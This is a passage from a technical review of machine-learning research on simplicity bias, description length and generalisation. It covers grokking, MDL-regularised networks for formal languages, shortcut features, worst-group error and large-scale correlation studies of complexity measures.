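Varma and colleagues also predicted that grokking could reverse. They took networks that had learned to add and trained them further on a small part of the data. When that part was below the critical size, test accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, and the size at which this happened barely depended on the strength of weight decay. This is good evidence for the theory, because the networks had already learned the rule and the remaining examples still followed it. The researchers also expected that some networks trained near the critical size might end up with a mixture of the two circuits. Of 200 networks trained on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six settled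 at an intermediate test accuracy, such as 83%.

However, some networks grok without weight decay, so the explanation is incomplete. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar effect. They also point out that a sharp jump requires a gap between the two kinds of circuit, with nothing in between for the network to learn. Language modelling, which involves spelling, grammar and much else, probably has no such gap.

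### Counting the bits in the weights

DeMoss and colleagues measured how many bits a network's weights take up as it groks. Compressing the weights directly reveals very little, because most of their digits are noise from the random starting values and from training, which no program can compress. DeMoss and colleagues therefore first remove the detail that the network can do without:

1. They replace each layer's weight matrix with a low-rank approximation, if that takes fewer numbers.
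2. They round every number to a multiple of some step size.
3. They run the simplified network on the data and reject it if the loss has changed by more than a set tolerance.
4. They compress the numbers that remain with bzip2, an ordinary file-compression program, and record the size of the file.

A search program repeats this with different ranks and step sizes and keeps the smallest file. Its size is an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of a simplified network that performs about as well as the original.

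DeMoss and colleagues trained transformers to add, subtract, multiply and divide modulo 113. With regularisation, the file size rose as the networks memorised the training data and fell as they generalised. Without it, the file size stayed high and test accuracy never rose.

The main results used a generous tolerance of 1, which lets the typical probability of the right answer drop from nearly 1 to about 0.37. But the file sizes also rose and fell at other tolerances. The quality of the compression mattered more than the tolerance. With rounding alone, the files were about twice as large, and the fall in size was no longer clear for addition and subtraction in networks with ordinary weight decay.

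Even the smallest files were too large for a useful description-length bound. DeMoss and colleagues trained on 20% of the addition pairs, or about 2,550 examples. With that many examples, the basic formula gives no guarantee for a network with no training errors unless the network fits into about 920 bytes.

The weight norm doesn't measure detail in the fine digits of the weights, or whether the rows of a matrix are combinations of a few patterns. DeMoss and colleagues therefore tried a stronger regulariser that combined weight decay, a penalty on rank, and random noise in the weights during training. The noise makes the fine digits useless for storing information. This regulariser produced smaller files than weight decay alone.

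### Whether simplification causes grokking

Later work mostly confirms that networks become simpler around the time they grok. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) estimated complexity differently, by rounding the weights, splitting their binary digits into small blocks, and looking up how often very small computer programs produce each block. This estimate fell as networks learned, rose when they overfitted, and tracked the delayed generalisation in grokking. *Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) also reports that several measures fall together, but describes the proposed explanation as "not a proof about SGD".

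However, the measures don't change at the same time. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimated how many separate features a network represents and found that this number dropped sharply exactly when the network generalised. The same network's learning coefficient rose early in training and then declined smoothly.

In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) tracked effective rank, which counts the directions a matrix uses but counts weak ones less. After networks trained on modular arithmetic had generalised, the effective rank of their first layer kept falling for tens of thousands of steps. A measurement taken when accuracy jumped was three to five times too high. The delay depended on the architecture. In one transformer, 87% of the fall had happened by the jump, but adding a standard component that rescales the network's internal values reduced this to 25%.

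If simplification often comes after generalisation, it may be a result of grokking and not its cause. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, tested this for rank in 29 transformers that memorised their training data within 250 steps and grokked between 6,500 and 21,000 steps. The effective rank of one of the main weight matrices fell fastest about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95%, whether a network grokked early or late. In 28 of the 29 networks, the rank began to fall only after test accuracy had started to rise.

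They then forced some matrices to have a low rank from the start by writing each as a product of two thinner matrices. Writing a matrix as a product changes how it trains even if its rank is unrestricted, so they compared the low-rank networks with a control that had the same product form at full rank. In a second, simpler kind of network, the product form alone made grokking seven to eight times faster, so without the control, low rank would have seemed helpful.

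In the transformer, the final solution needed about 13 directions in the main matrix. Capping the matrix at 32 directions made little difference, with networks grokking after 14,350 steps on average, compared with 14,100 for the control. With a cap of 16, only three of five networks grokked, and those took longer. Caps on the first layer were more harmful, and 15 of 20 networks failed to grok. Mehendale and Chopra conclude that compression is a sign of grokking rather than its cause.

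This seems right for rank, but is less clear for simplicity in general. Low rank is only one way to have a short description, and Nanda and colleagues saw the adding circuit form and the weights shrink thousands of steps before the jump. A cap on rank also differs from a gradual preference for low rank, because a network may need many directions while it searches for a solution that uses only a few.

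Some experiments support the weight norm as a cause of grokking. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, Liu and colleagues could produce or eliminate grokking by controlling the norm of the initial weights. But weight decay hardly affected grokking in Mehendale and Chopra's simpler network, which took about 12,700 steps to grok with no weight decay and 13,400 with the most they tried. That network minimised squared error, which has a fixed target for each output and so doesn't reward ever-larger logits, unlike the loss the circuit-efficiency account was designed for.

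### A network that counts

A formal language is a set of strings that obey an exact rule. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) tested an LSTM on strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. An LSTM is a network that reads one symbol at a time, updates a small memory and predicts the next symbol. Once the first b appears, the rest of the string is predictable, including where it ends, so they measured accuracy on that part.

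They first built a perfect LSTM by hand. One memory cell adds 1 for each a and subtracts 1 for each b, and the network predicts the end of the string when the count reaches zero. This works for strings of any length.

They then trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 ways, varying the amount of data, the starting weights and the methods for preventing overfitting. The methods included L1 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, and L2, which penalises the sum of their squares. The network with the lowest loss on validation data had trained on strings with at most 21 a's. It was correct on strings with up to 72 a's, but at 73 it began to accept strings with one b missing. Its accuracy on strings with up to 1,500 a's was 77.3%, compared with 100% for the hand-built network.

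Part of the trouble is that L1 and L2 heavily penalise the hand-built network. The count stays exact only if some units are fully on or fully off, which requires large weights, mostly 127 or −127. Lan and colleagues proposed a penalty on description length instead. They write each weight as a fraction and encode its sign, numerator and denominator in binary, with extra digits that mark where each number ends.

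| Weight | As a fraction | Description length | Added to the L2 sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127 | 127/1 | 19 bits | 16,129 |
| 0.1 | 1/10 | 13 bits | 0.01 |
| 0.02234 | 1,117/50,000 | 57 bits | 0.0005 |

Under this code, the hand-built network takes about 3,920 bits. The best trained network and the networks around it take at least 5,800 bits, because gradient descent produces weights that can't be written as short fractions. The L2 penalty, in contrast, is far larger for the hand-built network than for the others.

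To see which networks each objective would favour, Lan and colleagues varied the weights of the hand-built network along two random directions. With the description-length penalty, the hand-built network had the best score among the 2,601 points they checked. With L2, a nearby point scored better and had an accuracy of 99.87%. With L1, the best-scoring point had an accuracy of 100%, 96% or 0%, depending on the strength of the penalty. So the usual penalties don't always reduce accuracy much near the hand-built network. However, a two-dimensional slice can't rule out better or worse solutions elsewhere.

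The comparison also somewhat favours description length, because Lan and colleagues designed the network with the code in mind. For instance, they used 127 instead of 128 because it takes fewer bits to encode. Sterkenburg and colleagues warn about this dependence on encoding. However, a code that uses few bits for whole numbers and simple fractions is a natural choice for a counting task.

### Six languages and a genetic search

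In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to six languages. They used recurrent networks whose units can connect in any pattern and follow different output rules. The code describing each network covers this structure as well as the weights.

A small change to a weight can greatly change the length of its fraction, so gradient descent can't minimise the description length. Abudy and colleagues used a genetic algorithm instead, which makes random changes to a population of networks and tends to keep those with better scores. They put a correct network into the starting population to see whether the search would keep it under each objective. The table gives the percentage by which the final network's test loss exceeded the best possible loss. The networks in the last column had a size limit but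 no penalty.

| Language | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's, then as many b's | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| a's, then as many b's, then as many c's | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Matched brackets of one kind | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Matched brackets of two kinds | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Nested additions, such as ((1+1)+1) | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| A fragment of English | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

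Description length did best in every row, though L1 was nearly as good on the first two languages. When the search could change only the weights, all the objectives stayed within about 1.3% of the optimum on the first three languages, but L2 was still 11% above it for two kinds of bracket and 39% for the English fragment.

The percentages are less precise than they look. Of the 18 networks that used L1, L2 or no penalty, 16 gave some possible symbol a probability of exactly zero, which makes the loss infinite. Abudy and colleagues replaced these zeros with 10^−10, and a different value would have changed the percentages.

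The scores are also a poor measure of performance on very long strings, because the test weights each string by its probability. In the first language, a string with 73 or more a's comes up less than once in 100 billion draws. A network that failed at 73 a's, like Lan's, would lose almost nothing on this test.

The description-length penalty didn't always keep the exact rule. In the task with two kinds of bracket, the search replaced the correct 579-bit network with a 327-bit network that needed about nine more bits to encode the 500 training strings. The smaller network is better by the MDL principle, even though it is only approximately right. When the search could change only the weights, it found a 490-bit network with no loss of accuracy. At nine bits per 500 strings, the 490-bit network would have a shorter total description length than the 327-bit one only if there were more than about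 9,000 strings.

Abudy and colleagues also started gradient descent from three correct networks. With an L1 or L2 penalty on the weights, the test loss ended 0.3% to 5.0% above the optimum. With no penalty, it ended at most 1.0% above, and the one network at 1.0% had started at 0.8%. At the single penalty strength they tried, penalising the size of the weights gave worse results than using no penalty.

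### A description-length objective for transformers

In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) looked for a description-length objective that suits transformers and gradient descent. They wanted a code that would make any regularity in the data worth learning. Ideally, the shortest message under this code would be longer than under any other two-part code by at most a constant number of bits that does not depend on the data.

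A transformer of fixed size can't meet this condition, because it can run only programs that need limited time and memory. Shaw and colleagues prove that a series of codes for larger and larger transformers can approach it. In their proof, one fixed set of weights makes the transformer act as an interpreter for a general-purpose programming language. Extra tokens before the input hold the program, and the code counts only the program's length. More layers let the program run longer, and more tokens give it more memory.

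They also prove that a version suitable for gradient descent exists. It replaces each exact weight with a probability distribution and penalises the KL divergence from a prior, as in a PAC-Bayes bound. The prior consists of several bell curves that many weights share, so the penalty is small if the weights cluster around a few values. The prior can also be adjusted during training.

The guarantee is limited because the constant may be large compared with the description length of any particular rule, and because the theorem concerns only the minimum of the objective, which training may not reach.

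Shaw and colleagues tested the second point on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of binary digits contains an odd number of ones. They trained one transformer with the usual loss and two with the new objective, one starting from random weights and the other from weights that implement the correct rule. All three got every training example right, but their accuracy on longer strings differed greatly.

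| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the model | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Usual loss | not measured | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | Description length | 870 | 100% |

The objective strongly favours the correct solution, which takes about 3,000 times fewer bits, but gradient descent didn't find it from a random start. Parity has a very short program, so a short program evidently isn't enough to make a rule easy for a transformer to learn.

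To find out what had gone wrong, Shaw and colleagues gave a small two-layer network the easier task of copying its input. Training again failed to find the short solution. The prior had collapsed into a single broad cluster, whereas the solution they set by hand used several narrow ones, which give each weight a much shorter description. They suggest looking for training methods that prevent this collapse, or for different codes.

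## Experiments in which the simpler rule is the wrong one

Suppose a network receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either +1 or −1, and has to return their product. If x₂ is +1 in every training example, the product always equals x₁, so a network that ignores x₂ and returns x₁ makes no training errors. But when x₂ is −1, the product is −x₁, so the same network is wrong every time.

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, asked which function a network learns when the training data leave out part of the input space in this way. They measure simplicity by degree. Any function of such inputs can be written as a sum of products of the inputs, each with its own coefficient. The degree of a product is the number of inputs in it, so x₁x₂ has degree two. Among the functions that fit the training data, the lowest-degree one puts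 as little weight as possible on the highest-degree products, then as little as possible on the next highest, and so on.

In one experiment, the target was again the product of two inputs, and the other 13 inputs were irrelevant. The training data contained every combination except those in which both relevant inputs were −1. The lowest-degree function that fits this data is x₁ + x₂ − 1, which gives −3 when both are −1, whereas the correct answer is +1. A transformer learned a function very close to this one.

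Networks arrive at low-degree functions for different reasons. In a two-layer network with a fixed random first layer, these functions need smaller weights. The squared norm needed for a product of k out of d inputs grows at least in proportion to d^k, so with 100 inputs each extra factor multiplies it by roughly 100. In linear networks, the cause is the order of learning. If the weights start out very small, the last layer's bias changes much faster than anything else. When an input has the same value in every training example, the bias accounts for its contribution before the weight on that input has had time to grow.

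The tendency isn't universal. Ordinary fully connected networks kept some weight on the higher-degree products. So did a transformer that processed its inputs in order, as language models do, but without explicit position information. In one arrangement it learned 0.45x₁ + 0.55x₁x₂, which gives −0.1x₁ when x₂ is −1. This has the right sign but is close to zero. In six of the eight arrangements, the coefficient of the product was at most 0.15.

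*Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that the lowest-degree function that fits the training data never depends on an input that stayed constant in training. If it did, replacing that input with its constant value would give a lower-degree function that fits equally well.

A low-degree function can have a long description. Abbe and colleagues also trained a fully connected network to multiply 15 inputs, using only examples with a limited number of −1s. The true rule is a single product, but the lowest-degree function that fits all examples with up to six −1s is a sum of 9,949 products. As the limit on the number of −1s fell, the network learned more of the low-degree terms and less of the true product. Abbe and colleagues suggest that a preference for short descriptions may often suit reasoning tasks better than a preference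 for low degree. It might well help with the 15 inputs, but it wouldn't help in the opening example, because x₁ is also shorter than x₁x₂.

### Networks that ignore a better feature

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity differently, by how few straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. A linear feature needs one piece, because a single threshold separates the classes. A five-slab feature needs four, because the two classes alternate in five bands.

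Their first dataset had one linear feature and 49 five-slab features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. Shuffling the linear feature among the test examples reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 others had no effect. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way, and a wide fully connected network did so even with 249 complex features. The networks could learn the slab features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the linear feature was missing.

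The same thing happened with images. Each image showed either a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car or a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them scored 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone.

In these two tests, the simple feature was as reliable as the complex ones, so ignoring the complex ones did not reduce accuracy on new data from the same source. Shah and colleagues then made the linear feature uninformative in 10% of examples, which limits its accuracy to 95%, and combined it with seven-slab features that were always right. Fully connected networks of six sizes scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on the test data, and about 50% when the linear feature was shuffled. Networks trained on the slabs alone scored 100%. The preference for simplicity therefore hurt even in-distribution generalisation,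 and a search over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay didn't fix it. The description-length formula of Marty and colleagues allows for this, since a dataset can be large enough for a network to learn a complex feature when no simpler one is available, but too small for the feature's higher accuracy to make up for the extra bits needed to describe it.

Relying on one feature also makes a network easy to attack. A classifier that averaged the evidence from all d features would be hard to fool, because an attacker would have to change many of them, and the change needed would grow as √d. A small change to one feature was enough to fool the trained networks. Shah and colleagues computed a single change that fooled each network on most inputs, and at least 99.3% of it fell on the simplest feature. Averaging several networks or training on attacked examples helped somewhat,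 but the networks still ignored all the complex features.

Shah and colleagues suggest that shortcuts in real data are also simple features, which would explain why networks rely on them so heavily. This is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can count the straight pieces that "beak" or "water" would need in a natural photograph. Morwani, Batra and colleagues point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) that there is no general definition of a feature, which is why such experiments use partly artificial data.

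### Larger networks and rare groups

The bird photographs from earlier sections come from a dataset called Waterbirds, which has four groups, one for each combination of two kinds of bird and two backgrounds. A model's worst-group error is its error rate on the group where it is least accurate. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) measured how this error changes with model size in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. They also trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which blond men are rare. For both datasets, they upweighted the rare groups so that all four groups counted equally in the training loss.

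On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6% on new photographs. The largest networks made no training errors and had a lower average error, but their worst-group error exceeded 60%. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues trained only the last layer of a model and varied the number of random units feeding into it. The best model had 90 units and a worst-group error of 26.6%. No model large enough to fit all the training data had a worst-group error below 42.4%.

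In their explanation, a simple solution is one with a small weight norm, and the norm grows with the number of examples the model has to memorise. Suppose there are 1,000 photographs and the background matches the bird in 950 of them. A model that uses the background has to memorise the other 50. If the bird is hard to make out in 100 of the photographs, a model that uses the bird has to memorise those 100. The background model is therefore simpler, although it will fail on new photographs in which the background doesn't match.

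Upweighting the 50 mismatched photographs doesn't change this for a large model, because it can memorise them all. Discarding matching photographs does change it. If only 50 of those remain, making 100 photographs in total, the background model still has to memorise 50, but the bird model has to memorise only about ten. Sagawa and colleagues tried this on CelebA, keeping 3.4% of the training data. A large network then had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, slightly better than the 11.3% of the small network trained on all the data.

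In simulations, larger models did worse on rare groups only if those groups were rare enough and the misleading feature was clear enough compared with the right one. The effect also depends on upweighting. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, trained image and language networks without upweighting and found that larger ones did no worse on rare groups. On Waterbirds, a pretrained network with 152 layers had a worst-group error about 18% lower than one with 18 layers. Networks that started from random weights didn't benefit from size. Sagawa and colleagues had also found that models without upweighting did badly on the worst group whatever their size. These experiments therefore show that upweighting stops working when a model can memorise the exceptions, not that large networks are generally more prone to shortcuts.

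*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between a model's reliance on a misleading feature and its test loss, so relying on the feature can improve performance on in-distribution test data. According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), a preference for simplicity can harm some groups even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because some groups are more complex for networks than others.

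### Weakening the preference

If one network relies on the simplest feature, a second could be trained to use another. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) trained a set of similar networks on the same data and penalised them for responding to the same parts of the input. They measured the response by the input gradient, which is how much the output changes with each pixel. In the digit-and-photograph images, for example, if one network responds to the digit, the penalty pushes the others towards the photograph. The method gave the best results at the time on recognition tasks with biased training data and on tests across visual domains, such as photographs and drawings.

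In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the networks' ReLU with an activation function of adjustable shape, made of straight segments between about 50 points. An inner loop trained a new network with the current shape, and an outer loop adjusted the shape to improve the network's accuracy on held-out data. This produced an activation function suited to one task, which other networks could then use from the start of training.

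The complexity of a trained network was measured by moving in a straight line from one training input to another and adding up the size of every rise and fall in the output. An output that rises steadily from 0 to 1 scores 1, while one that rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 and rises to 1 again scores 3.

On four standard image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, the new activation functions hardly improved classification. When the search started from a ReLU, it ended at a smooth version very similar to the GeLU, which many modern networks already use. The default preference therefore seems close to ideal for this task, perhaps because researchers developed these networks largely by trying to classify images.

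The result was different on the same images when the network had to output the class as a number instead of choosing among ten options. A 3 and an 8 look alike, but their outputs have to be five apart. ReLU networks did worse on this task than on ordinary classification. Learned activation functions closed part of the gap, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions.

Ordinary networks were also weak on tables of data. On 16 datasets, they generally did worse than decision trees, which split the data at sharp thresholds. Learned activation functions closed the gap, and giving each column its own function sometimes put the networks ahead. The best level of complexity varied between datasets, and ReLUs did well on some. These results are compatible with Goldblum and colleagues' finding that one preference can work across many kinds of data, but they suggest that networks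 with the usual preference are often less accurate than they could be.

The largest gains came on arithmetic. Across 22 small algorithmic tasks, networks with ReLUs averaged 19.9% accuracy, while networks with a single activation function learned on all the tasks together averaged 61.5%. On modular addition, learned activation functions made networks generalise about ten times sooner and practically eliminated grokking. These functions looked like sine waves, which fits Nanda and colleagues' finding that a transformer adds numbers using their sines and cosines.

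Addition is complex by Teney and colleagues' measure because the function has many rises and falls, but it has a short description in terms of sines, so their measure doesn't show that addition needs a complex solution. Changing the activation function changes which functions are easy to express, much as changing the programming language changes which programs are short. Teney and colleagues also found networks with equal complexity but different accuracy, and they stress that complexity is only one aspect of a network's inductive bias.

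They also tested shortcuts, using images that combined a digit with a photograph from one of ten classes. A network with ReLUs used only the digit, and its accuracy was no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. One learned activation function shifted the network towards the photograph, and another shifted it towards the digit. With enough training, however, the networks came to rely mainly on the simple features again, and their accuracy on the photographs never reached that of a network trained on photographs alone.

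### Strengthening the preference in image models

Most of these experiments used small networks, but in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) studied versions of CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. They strengthened the preference for simple functions by making the ReLUs smoother. A setting called β controls the smoothness. It is 1 for an ordinary ReLU and lower for smoother ones.

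Chang and colleagues measured simplicity by frequency. The low frequencies of an image are its broad, gradual changes in colour and brightness, and the high frequencies are its fine detail. They blended one frequency band of an image into another image and recorded how much the model's output changed. In a 50-layer model, the ratio of low-frequency to high-frequency sensitivity rose from 1.59 at β = 1 to 2.39 at β = 0.7.

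The table gives that model's accuracy, in percent, after further training on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10.1 and 10.2 are later collections of images from the same ten classes. The PGD and MI-FGSM attacks use the network's gradients to choose small changes to the pixels, while the Pixle attack uses only the network's output scores.

| Test | β = 1.0 | β = 0.9 | β = 0.8 | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 96.4 | 96.7 |
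| CIFAR-10.1 | 90.2 | 90.9 | 91.4 | 92.3 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 87.7 | 87.2 |
| Noise, blur, fog and similar | 79.7 | 79.5 | 81.3 | 78.6 |
| PGD attack | 41.2 | 40.7 | 28.1 | 26.6 |
| MI-FGSM attack | 27.5 | 23.2 | 20.9 | 17.7 |
| Pixle attack | 15.6 | 17.8 | 12.8 | 3.6 |

A stronger preference for simplicity modestly improved performance on the new collections but seriously harmed it under attack. The harm under attack also appeared in a vision transformer, whose accuracy against PGD rose from 21.7% to 32.5% when Chang and colleagues weakened the preference. A change that improves OOD generalisation can therefore reduce adversarial robustness, so the claim that simplicity makes a network "robust" is too vague to be useful.

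The results for changed conditions are also less consistent than they appear in the table. On iWildCam, a collection of photographs from wildlife cameras, the 50-layer model had its best average score at β = 0.9, but only its in-distribution score improved, from 42.5 to 46.2. Its OOD score fell slightly, from 27.4 to 27.0. A 101-layer model's OOD score did rise, from 27.5 to 30.9. The vision transformer's OOD score rose from 24.7 to about 26.6 whether Chang and colleagues strengthened its preference or weakened it, so differences of this size may not mean much.

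Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, made simplicity part of the training objective. They gradually blend one input into another, record the network's output along the way, and fit a polynomial to the result. The polynomial is a sum of standard curves, the Chebyshev polynomials, and the kth curve has degree k. If its coefficient is c_k, the effective degree is

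|c₁| + 2|c₂| + 3|c₃| + …

averaged over many pairs of inputs. An output that rises from 0 to 1 in a straight line has an effective degree of 0.5. One that rises to 1 and falls back in a parabola has an effective degree of 1, and one that rises and falls four times can have an effective degree of 4.

Adding this quantity to the loss raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a small vision transformer from 87.8% to 90.8%. Standard penalties on sharpness, or on sensitivity to the input, made almost no difference. On ImageNet, adding the quantity raised accuracy by 1.4 points with a basic training recipe and by 0.6 with a better one. So the default preference is not always strong enough even for image classification, at least in transformers. The penalty also slows training. A faster version, which reached 90.2% on CIFAR-10, took about 1.6 times as long as training without the penalty, and the version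 that reached 90.8% takes longer.

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP models on ImageNet and tested them on five collections with changed conditions, including sketches, artistic renderings and objects in unusual positions. The larger model's accuracy rose from 81.4% to 82.2% on ImageNet and from 53.7% to 55.3% on average across the five collections. It rose on each of the five, by between 0.6 and 3.2 points.

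Much of this may be a general improvement in accuracy rather than greater robustness to distribution shift, since the error rate fell by about 4.5% on ImageNet and 3.5% on the shifted datasets. But there is some evidence that the penalty also improves robustness. When Zhang and colleagues averaged the weights of each fine-tuned model with those of the original CLIP, in various proportions, the penalty gave a better combination of ImageNet and OOD accuracy throughout.

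The penalty did not reduce the network's reliance on the shortcut in Shah and colleagues' images of digits and photographs. With the digits shuffled, accuracy was 48.05% without the penalty and 47.95% with it. This is expected, because a network that uses only the digit can have a very smooth output. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when the simpler feature is less reliable.

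### Whether the data are to blame

One might reply that the networks didn't learn the wrong rule, because their training data didn't determine which rule was right. In the opening example, "return x₁" and "return the product" fit the training data equally well, and the matched bird photographs could be classified correctly by either the kind of bird or the kind of habitat.

The reply seems correct for this example and for the images of digits and photographs. The labels don't indicate that the photograph matters more than the digit. Someone building a digit reader would want the network to ignore the photograph, so the preference that Shah and colleagues call a pitfall would help them. The same ambiguity can cause an agent to learn the wrong goal when its training rewards are consistent with more than one goal.

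A different preference can pick the right rule, but someone has to know which preference to use. Teney and colleagues found their two activation functions for shortcuts with two validation sets, one in which only the digit predicted the label and one in which only the photograph did, so the information about which feature to use came from those sets. Sagawa and colleagues needed to know the group of every training photograph to balance the groups. Chang and colleagues used tests that included the changed conditions to find that different values of β worked better for CIFAR-10 and iWildCam.

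Teney and colleagues (2021) state that out-of-distribution generalisation needs information beyond independent examples from a single source, such as data from several environments or counterfactual examples, which show how the label changes when part of the input changes. Training a diverse set of networks makes it more likely that one of them uses the right feature, but the original data don't show which one.

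Unlabelled data from the new conditions may not be enough either. Some methods adapt a network to such data by lowering the entropy of its predictions, which makes them more confident. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, ran one of these methods on blurred images with five random seeds. The final entropy was nearly the same each time, between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy had the second-worst accuracy. Keeping several different solutions and combining their predictions improved accuracy by 1 to 4% across their tests. This reduces the risk of a bad choice but doesn't identify the right rule.

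The reply is weaker when the training data favour the better rule, because the network's preference can keep it from using that evidence well. In Shah and colleagues' noisy dataset, the networks used the linear feature even though it was sometimes wrong and the slab features never were. In Waterbirds, the mismatched photographs are evidence that the background is unreliable, but a large network can memorise them and keep using the background.

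The same is true of the tables and the arithmetic tasks, where the default preference lowered accuracy on new data from the same source. An ordinary validation set is enough to choose a better preference for these tasks, and Teney and colleagues used one to find their activation functions. When a shortcut works equally well on all data from the training source, a validation set from that source can't help. Choosing a better preference then requires some knowledge of how the new conditions will differ.

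## Comparisons across many trained networks

Researchers can also test whether simplicity helps by training hundreds or thousands of networks in ordinary ways, calculating the complexity of each, and checking whether the simpler ones generalise better. This lets them compare many measures of simplicity at once without needing to know the right rule. But the result is only a correlation, and it can depend heavily on which networks they chose to train.

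### How a third factor can mislead

Most of these studies use Kendall's rank correlation. For every pair of networks, researchers check whether the more complex one also has the larger generalisation gap. The correlation is the share of pairs where it has the larger gap, minus the share where it has the smaller gap. It is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. A correlation of 0.5 means that the complexity measure puts three out of four pairs in the right order.

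The table gives six invented networks that differ in width and in learning rate, which sets the size of the steps that training takes.

| Learning rate | Width | Complexity | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Narrow | 8 | 11% |
| 0.001 | Wide | 9 | 10% |
| 0.01 | Narrow | 5 | 8% |
| 0.01 | Wide | 6 | 7% |
| 0.1 | Narrow | 2 | 5% |
| 0.1 | Wide | 3 | 4% |

Of the 15 pairs, the more complex network has the larger gap in the 12 with different learning rates and the smaller gap in the three with the same learning rate. Anyone who used the measure to choose between two networks with the same learning rate would therefore be wrong every time, even though the overall correlation, (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6, looks like good evidence for simplicity.

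Among networks of the same width, the correlation between complexity and the generalisation gap is 1. Even this doesn't show that complexity affects generalisation, because a higher learning rate might reduce each separately. If so, reducing complexity in some other way would leave the gap unchanged.

### Forty measures of complexity

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues ran the first large study of this kind in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They chose three values for each of seven settings (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and type of optimiser) and trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with every combination, 2,187 in all. Repeats and a second dataset, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), brought the total to more than 10,000 networks. They then tested more than 40 measures.

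Each training run stopped when the training loss reached about 0.01. If every run had instead lasted a fixed number of steps, some networks would have fitted the data more closely than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted much of the difference in generalisation. The measures could depend on the weights, the optimiser and the training data, but not on a validation set.

To limit the influence of third factors, Jiang and colleagues also calculated the correlation within small groups of networks that differed in only one setting, and averaged the results. For the invented table, this controlled average is 0, because the correlation is 1 when only the learning rate varies and −1 when only the width does. In their own collection, a measure that depended on a network's depth and was otherwise random would have had an overall correlation of 0.362 but a controlled average of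 0.11.

| Measure | Overall correlation | Controlled average |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Bound based on how far each layer can stretch its input | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Weight norm | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Noise in the gradients at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 |
| Sharpness, relative to the size of the weights | 0.484 | 0.516 |

Larger networks generalised better, so the correlation between the number of weights and the generalisation gap had the wrong sign. The weight norm predicted the gap little better than chance, partly because of dropout, which switches off random units during training. More dropout usually reduced the gap but increased the norm. The path norm, which multiplies the squared weights along each route through the network and adds up the products, did much better.

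The best measure was a version of sharpness based on how much the weights must change, relative to their size, before the training error reaches 10%. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points to the true generalisation gap. This noisy gap had a controlled average of 0.487, slightly lower than that of sharpness, but its overall correlation was much higher, at 0.714.

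They also tested how much each measure helps predict which of two networks has the larger gap when up to two of their settings are already known. In the least favourable case, sharpness removed 5.4% of the remaining uncertainty, more than any other measure, and the number of weights removed none. The 5.4% is a better result than it seems, because even the true gap, with five points of noise added, removed only 5.0%.

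### Worst cases instead of averages

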